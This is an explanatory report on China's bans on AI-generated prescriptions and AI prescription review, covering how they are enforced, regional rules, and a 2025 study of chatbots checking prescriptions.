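Some coverage made this easy to miss. The China Daily headline does not mention internet hospitals, and Radio Free Asia set the ban against a "rush" to use AI for diagnosis and treatment plans, as if Hunan were trying to stop it. Radio Free Asia also quoted Wei Zining, director of a research institute on AI in hospital management, who said that doctors could use AI to read images, organise data and draw up treatment plans so long as it only assisted them. Hospitals did not take the notice as a general ban on AI. China Daily's *Medical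 AI deepens roots across hospitals* (October 2026) reported that more of them were developing their own large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and building AI into daily work.

Some of the coverage also got earlier rules wrong. Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health* (2025) correctly reported that Hunan was not the first place to act, but it counted Beijing among those that had "issued relevant bans". Zhang Qihuai, a Beijing lawyer, made a similar claim to reporters. Both claims seem to mistake Beijing's 2023 draft for a rule in force.

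### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Global Times wrote that the notice had set off "heated discussions", but it quoted no member of the public. Verified doctors on the social media apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin were posting videos testing DeepSeek, which most of them judged fairly reliable, but these videos were not about Hunan's rule. Most of the recorded reaction to the notice comes from experts whom journalists approached, and nearly all of them supported it.

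Supporters of the ban argued mainly about responsibility. Zhuang Yiqiang, a former secretary of the Chinese Hospital Association, told Global Times that a machine cannot hold the right to prescribe and that, if AI wrote prescriptions, it would be hard to decide who was accountable after an accident. A ban makes clear who is accountable and should make doctors more careful.

This is convincing when no doctor has looked at the case, but less so when a doctor signs what the software suggests, because the doctor can already be held responsible under the law. Fu Jian, a lawyer in Henan, told Red Star News that a doctor who passes DeepSeek's prescription straight to a patient has endorsed the treatment and must answer for any resulting malpractice. People who treat themselves on a chatbot's advice are in a worse position, since both Fu and Zhang thought that DeepSeek would generally escape liability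 because it tells users that its answers are for reference only.

So the accountability argument does not by itself justify banning software drafts that a doctor approves. A better reason for the ban is that a doctor can sign a draft, and so take the blame for it, without thinking about it. A doctor paid for each prescription might accept the small risk of a lawsuit and approve hundreds of drafts a day, and the patient would gain little from knowing whom to sue.

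### Errors, saved time and patient data

Wang Lixiang, a former head of emergency medicine at a military hospital in Beijing, told Global Times that patients without medical training cannot describe an illness accurately, so an AI that relies on their account may miss what matters. He added that prescription drugs can cause serious side effects or dependence. The first problem also affects human doctors who consult only by text chat. They can ask again when an answer makes no sense, or send the patient to a hospital, though a good chatbot can now do much the same.

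Journalists gathered little evidence on the other side. Xie Yuancai, head of thoracic surgery at Peking University Shenzhen Hospital, gave DeepSeek the details of a typical patient with a lung nodule and found that its advice largely matched the doctors'. Surgery later confirmed an early cancer. But one typical case, described by a surgeon, is little evidence of how DeepSeek would advise a confused patient who leaves out half of their medicines. Lu Xi also thought AI was weaker on complex cases and on tailoring a diagnosis to the individual. These judgements were about the models of early 2025 and apply less to better ones.

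Supporters of AI mostly stressed the time it saves. Chen Jiale, an emergency doctor at the Fujian hospital, told 福建卫生报 that AI had cut repetitive paperwork and left more time for patients. A study from Hunan suggests that AI could also speed up prescription checks. *AI工具辅助医保双通道外配处方点评的效果评价* (鞠, 唐 and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 138 insured prescriptions that a hospital had issued between January and March 2025, using human review as the standard. Three of the chatbots averaged between 20 and 90 seconds, significantly faster than people. Speed alone does not show that a review is sound, but this use is compatible with the notice because the chatbots checked prescriptions that already existed, and so is using AI for paperwork, as Chen described. Neither example supports letting AI write prescriptions, and nobody in the coverage argued for that.

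A heart specialist at a leading Beijing hospital, by contrast, expected the rule to change very little. The specialist told Red Star News that hospital doctors did not use AI to prescribe anyway and that, as far as the specialist knew, duty doctors on drug-buying platforms also wrote their own prescriptions. The specialist still welcomed the notice as a clearer statement of the rule, now that so many hospitals used AI. This account is probably right about large hospitals but less reliable about the platforms, which the specialist knew only from outside and where journalists had been finding automatic prescriptions since before 2022.

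Patient data received the least attention. In remarks to state television that Radio Free Asia repeated, Kang Dan, a nurse at the Huaihua No. 2 People's Hospital in Hunan, welcomed automated guidance and drug delivery but warned about nursing ethics, data security and privacy. The ban on AI-generated prescriptions does little to protect patient data, because a hospital could obey it and still feed thousands of medical records to a model for other purposes. Running DeepSeek on the hospital's own computers, as the three Hunan hospitals did, lowers the risk that records reach an outside company, but staff can still misuse the records and attackers can still steal them.

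## Enforcement against online hospitals, pharmacies and platforms, 2025 to 2026

The 2022 clause banning AI-generated prescriptions carries no penalty, so an official who finds such a prescription has to charge the doctor, hospital or seller with some other offence. Medical and drug law contain several that could apply, but their drafters did not have software in mind.

### Offences and fines

National laws set a range for each fine, and local authorities publish scales that divide the range into steps. The Hunan Health Commission's scale, *湖南省卫生健康行政处罚裁量权基准* (2024), has applied since 16 May 2024. Four of the offences it lists could plausibly cover an automated prescription.

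| Offence | National range | Lowest step in Hunan | Highest step in Hunan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor signs a diagnosis or treatment certificate without examining the patient | 10,000 to 30,000 yuan | Up to 15,000 yuan for a first offence without harm | At least 25,000 yuan, with suspension or loss of licence |
| Person who is not a doctor practises medicine | 2 to 10 times the illegal gains | 2 to 4 times, for under three months without harm | 7 to 10 times, for example for over six months |
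| Institution uses unqualified staff for medical work | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to 30,000 yuan for one or two people | At least 70,000 yuan for five or more, with loss of licence or an order to stop |
| Institution has inadequate systems for medical quality or technology | 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | Up to 20,000 yuan | At least 40,000 yuan, with a possible order to stop |

None of these offences fits well. A doctor who signs an AI-generated prescription without reading it has arguably not examined the patient, but the offence of signing without an examination concerns certificates, and a prescription may not count as one. The two offences about unqualified people fit poorly because a program is neither a person nor a member of staff.

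The last offence looks the easiest to apply, because an inspector would only have to show that the hospital lacked proper controls, not who wrote a particular prescription. A fine of 50,000 yuan is small for a hospital that issues thousands of online prescriptions a day, so the order to stop is the greater threat. Hunan's scale also covers breaches of the general rules on prescriptions, so these four offences are not a complete list.

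Beijing applies the same national ranges using its own scale, the Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *北京市卫生健康行政处罚裁量细则* (2025), which also sets how long each penalty stays public. A public venue that operates without a health permit for less than a month pays 500 to 1,000 yuan and stays on the public record for 12 months. After more than two months without a permit, the fine is 3,000 to 5,000 yuan and the record lasts 36 months. Records of older penalties may therefore have expired. The city never publishes some of the smallest fines, such as those for smoking.

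Drug regulators have separate powers over sellers. National rules in force since January 2024 bar pharmacies from selling prescription drugs without a review by a pharmacist or other qualified person. Under the Beijing drug regulator's inspection sheet, inspectors check this in pharmacies' records of staff on duty, prescription reviews and sales. Article 62 of the Drug Administration Law requires platforms to vet and supervise the sellers they host, as Han Kun explains.

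Jiang Yang, a lawyer in Hunan, described the possible sanctions in Legal Daily's *推动医药电商平台提升治理能力* (2026). A platform that fails to supervise its sellers may be warned or fined, and in the worst cases may lose the right to handle medicines. A seller can lose its drug licence, and the people responsible can be banned from the industry. If insurance money is involved, the insurer can also end its contract.

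### The cases on record

The closest recorded case is from Hunan, where in 2025 an internet hospital in Xingsha, Changsha County, had non-doctors log in to doctors' accounts and issue electronic prescriptions. After a complaint, officials ordered it to stop practising illegally and fined it, according to Huasheng Online, which does not give the amount or name the authority. Under the Physicians Law, the local health department handles illegal practice.

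This case did not involve AI, but prescriptions written by software would have looked much the same to the patient and the pharmacy, because they too would have carried the name of a real doctor who did not write them. By Huasheng's account, it took a complaint to expose the arrangement.

Officials find it easier to punish faulty records. In May 2026 the health commission of Yinchuan, a city in north-west China, fined a hospital doctor 10,000 yuan over an inpatient diagnosis from February 2023 that lacked the doctor's electronic signature. The commission's list of penalties for April and May 2026 also includes a doctor fined the same amount over consent forms that a patient had not signed by hand. Neither case involved online care or AI. In both, officials could prove the offence from the file alone, without working out how the doctor had reached a decision.

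The national drug regulator also ran a campaign in 2025 called Qingyuan ("clean source") against offences in the drug trade, including online sales. It has published dozens of drug cases in recent years, nearly half of them connected with online sales, according to a People's Daily commentary, *全面筑牢网络购药安全防线* (2026). The commentary lists AI prescribing and AI review among the industry's problems but describes no case in which either was the central issue.

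A limited search found no published penalty for AI-generated prescriptions in Beijing, Hunan or anywhere else in China up to early December 2026. This is weak evidence that no such penalty exists, because cities and counties publish their own decisions, some of which expire. Decisions also normally name the legal offence, so a decision to fine a hospital for inadequate quality systems might not mention AI. The ban has no well-known test case, so hospitals have little idea how an inspector would prove a breach or what penalty they would face.

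### Prescriptions in ten seconds

Journalists found suspicious prescriptions more easily than inspectors did. In July 2026, two newspaper commentaries reported on press tests of online pharmacies. A Beijing Youth Daily piece, *线上买药“秒开处方”用药安全底线不容失守* (2026), said that a ten-second online consultation could produce a prescription without medical records. It also mentioned earlier cases in which someone obtained sleeping pills using a minor's identity, and someone bought 180 tablets at once through one account.

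The Workers' Daily commentary, *线上买药“秒开方”？安全不能让位于速度* (2026), described a system generating prescriptions after customers ticked a few boxes. On one platform, going from uploading a prescription to paying took five seconds, with no human pharmacist involved. The five-second figure concerns prescription review, because the customer already had a prescription. Both articles relay other journalists' tests without naming the platforms or saying how many purchases the testers made, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

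Speed also does not show who or what wrote the prescription. If a prescription for a blood pressure drug appears ten seconds after a customer ticks three boxes, a language model could have written it, but so could a simple script that pairs each drug with a suitable diagnosis and a standard dose. A doctor might have been clicking through a queue, or an employee might have been using the doctor's account, as in Changsha County.

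The law treats these possibilities differently. Using a model breaches the AI ban, and using a script probably does too. The hurried doctor has neglected the consultation but may have written the prescription personally. The employee is practising medicine illegally. A slow prescription is no better evidence of who or what wrote it, since a platform could program its software to wait three minutes before replying.

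The best evidence of who or what wrote a prescription would be a log of each change to the form, with the time and the account that made it. If the drug and dose were already there when the doctor opened the case, someone or something else had filled them in. The software's server logs could then show whether they came from a model, a template or the patient's last prescription. If the form was blank and the doctor's account filled it in over a minute or two, the doctor probably wrote it, although the doctor could have copied it from a chatbot in another window.

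Patterns across many prescriptions would also help. An account that signs 300 prescriptions an hour averages 12 seconds on each, too little time for a doctor to read a patient's records, ask about side effects and choose a dose. This would be good evidence that nobody was giving proper care, but it wouldn't show whether AI was involved. Fujian's 2024 measures let the province collect the login data for such checks.

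Shanghai's drug regulator had too few staff for the number of online sellers, so it automated part of the search for evidence. *药品网络销售数字化监测模式设计与应用场景* (Zhuang, Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes six software robots that continuously scan the main trading platforms, flag likely offences and save electronic evidence. The robots should be good at spotting a shop that advertises a banned drug, but they are presumably much less useful for finding out who wrote a prescription, because the evidence for that is in the internet hospital's own system.

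### The drug regulator's guide of May 2026

On 25 May 2026 the NMPA published its 42-article Compliance Guide for Online Retail of Prescription Drugs (处方药网络零售合规指南) for sellers and platforms. Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Online Prescription Drug Sales* (2026) notes that online sales have become an important channel for patients who want branded and innovative medicines, so how strictly regulators apply the guide matters to legitimate buyers.

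The guide requires a diagnosis first, then a prescription, then the sale. Buyers must give their name, identity number and contact details. Sellers may not promote prescription drugs with free gifts, bundles, quizzes or livestreams, and they must take extra care when the patient is a minor.

Its main rule on AI concerns prescription review, not prescribing. Only a licensed pharmacist, not AI, may review a prescription, and the number each pharmacist reviews per day must stay within a reasonable range. This fills a gap in the 2022 Rules. According to Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026), platforms also may not use AI to renew prescriptions.

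Wu Yiwen, a law professor at Wuhan University, told Legal Daily that AI could now review prescriptions quite accurately but still produced plausible answers with fatal errors. Wu expects platforms to let AI assist and leave the final decision to a pharmacist. Jiang warned in the same interview that a pharmacist who gives a prescription only a token review after an AI screening would still be in breach. Jiang also thinks an incomplete review log would itself count as a violation. If regulators take that view, they could punish a pharmacy for the incomplete log without proving that AI did the review.

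Huasheng reports that platforms must use technical means to identify and block AI-generated and fake prescriptions that pass through them. Some fakes are easy to catch, for example when two customers use the same prescription code. AI-generated prescriptions are harder to detect. A platform that also runs the consultation software can check the logs, but one that receives only the finished prescription has no more information than a pharmacist would.

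The guide, which the People's Daily commentary attributes to the NMPA's general affairs department, is not formal law. To fine someone, a regulator would have to rely on the drug laws and the 2022 measures on online sales. Wu argues that high-speed AI review already broke those measures. The guide is useful because it spells out what compliance means, and industry officials told Sixth Tone that breaches would now be much easier to identify, prove and penalise. Lin Changqing, an NMPA official, said retailers would face suspension for serious violations but did not say for how long.

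The final text is also firmer than the September 2025 draft. According to the Workers' Daily commentary, several phrases such as "encourage" and "suggest" became "must" and "must not". The commentary cites as an example the rule on pharmacists, which also forbids other staff to review prescriptions. The guide is still not law, but the firmer wording makes it harder for a company to argue that it had only ignored advice.

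### How well the chatbots checked prescriptions

In a 2025 study, 鞠, 唐 and colleagues had four chatbots check 138 insured prescriptions. The study helps show why the NMPA wanted a pharmacist to decide. A Chengdu district's health research programme funded it, and a Hunan university's journal published it. The abstract gives results for three of the chatbots but not for the fourth, DeepSeek.

| Reviewer | Average time | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged | Faulty prescriptions missed | Detection rate |
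|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 276 seconds | Standard for comparison | Standard for comparison | Standard for comparison |
| Tencent Yuanbao | 90 seconds | 9.23% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Doubao | 36 seconds | 3.08% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Kimi Chat | 20 seconds | 3.08% | 75% | 12.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 130 sound prescriptions and eight faulty ones. If so, Doubao missed one faulty prescription, Yuanbao missed five and Kimi, the fastest, missed six. Each chatbot's detection rate is lower than the share of faulty prescriptions it caught, probably because the rate counts only cases where the chatbot found the same problem as the human reviewer.

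Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a tool meant to catch rare mistakes. Just 8 of the 138 prescriptions were faulty, so a pharmacist who approved them all without reading them would have been right 130 times. Only Doubao did better, with 133. Kimi was right 128 times and Yuanbao 121.

The missed prescriptions also show a risk in letting AI assist. The 2018 national norms on prescription review in hospitals make the pharmacist responsible for checking every item and allow software to help. They specifically require manual review of whatever the software flags or cannot check. A busy pharmacist might review only those cases and miss the six faulty prescriptions that Kimi passed.

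The study provides little evidence of how good AI review is now. It included only eight faulty prescriptions, so each one missed adds 12.5 percentage points to the miss rate, and the chatbots of 2025 were much weaker than today's. It also compared chatbots and human reviewers working separately, so the results do not show how well a pharmacist and a chatbot would do together, although the abstract includes a recommendation to examine that combination.

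A pharmacist who spends 276 seconds on each prescription could review about 100 in eight hours. Routine checks are probably quicker than this careful review of old prescriptions, but inspectors can use the figure as a rough benchmark for the guide's limit on daily reviews.

### Jiangxi and Hainan

Two provinces issued their own rules within two months of the NMPA's guide. Jiangxi's drug regulator, health commission and insurance administration issued a joint notice in June 2026. Hainan's drug regulator followed in July with measures that, according to Hainan Daily's *海南全面规范处方药零售管理* (2026), implement the guide and other policies. Both provinces ban AI-generated prescriptions, fake consultations and prescriptions written after the sale, and repeat the national ban on prescribing at a first visit.

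Hunan's 2025 notice relied on the insurer for enforcement, while in Jiangxi three authorities share it. The Jiangxi notice also restricts the pharmacies that bring in the customers. 舒 reports that pharmacies may not commission prescriptions from an internet hospital that uses AI to write them or holds fake consultations, and that the hospital must be a licensed physical institution with an insurance contract.

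This could work well, because an internet hospital that depends on referrals from pharmacies would lose its business. But a pharmacist cannot see how the hospital produces its prescriptions. Unless prescriptions were arriving within seconds all day, a pharmacy could reasonably say that it had checked the hospital's licence and knew nothing about the software.

Hainan's version is easier to apply. It forbids pharmacies to work with any institution that has a record of consultation or prescribing violations, which a pharmacy can look up if the authorities publish it. But few violations involving AI seem to be on record, and the rule still lets pharmacies work with a hospital whose violations have not been detected.

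Hainan also goes further on punishment. Its measures provide for administrative penalties, referral of criminal cases to prosecutors or police, and a public list of untrustworthy businesses for repeat offenders. It has also made prescription drug sales a priority of its annual drug safety campaign. Sellers must scan a tracing code for each pack and may not alter system data or hide sales. These records can show that a drug was sold before it was prescribed, but not who chose the drug.

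Besides relying on the insurance notice, Hunan has its own measures on online drug sales and bans both AI-generated prescriptions and AI review, according to Huasheng. In June 2026, Long Minghui, head of pharmacy at Hunan Cancer Hospital, proposed that regulators use review data to publish a warning list of internet hospitals with a high share of improper prescriptions. Pharmacies could check the list before choosing a partner, and no one would have to prove that AI was involved.

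### From prescribing to recommending

By autumn 2026, shopping platforms were using AI earlier in the sale. Jiefang Daily's *AI问诊荐药再到一键下单* (2026) reported in September that Meituan, Taobao and JD had built AI tools into their apps that ask about symptoms, recommend a product and link to its purchase page. In August, a user with a sore tongue bought a mouth spray that one of these tools had recommended. The spray contained alcohol, which was unsuitable for broken skin in the mouth, and caused several minutes of pain. The platform settled the complaint with a 200-yuan voucher.

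The ban on AI-generated prescriptions does not cover recommendations for products sold without a prescription. If the tool recommends a prescription drug and an internet hospital then issues a matching prescription, the sale closely resembles the old practice of choosing the drug before getting a prescription, and the doctor's role could be just as small.

Customers who suffer harm can go to court whether or not a regulator acts. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on disputes involving AI. Under the guidance, judges should consider how a system was used and the kind and degree of risk when they assign civil liability. Cui Lili, a digital economy researcher at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told Jiefang Daily that a "for reference only" label would not automatically protect a platform. A limited search found no new rule or ruling on AI-generated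 prescriptions between October and early December 2026.
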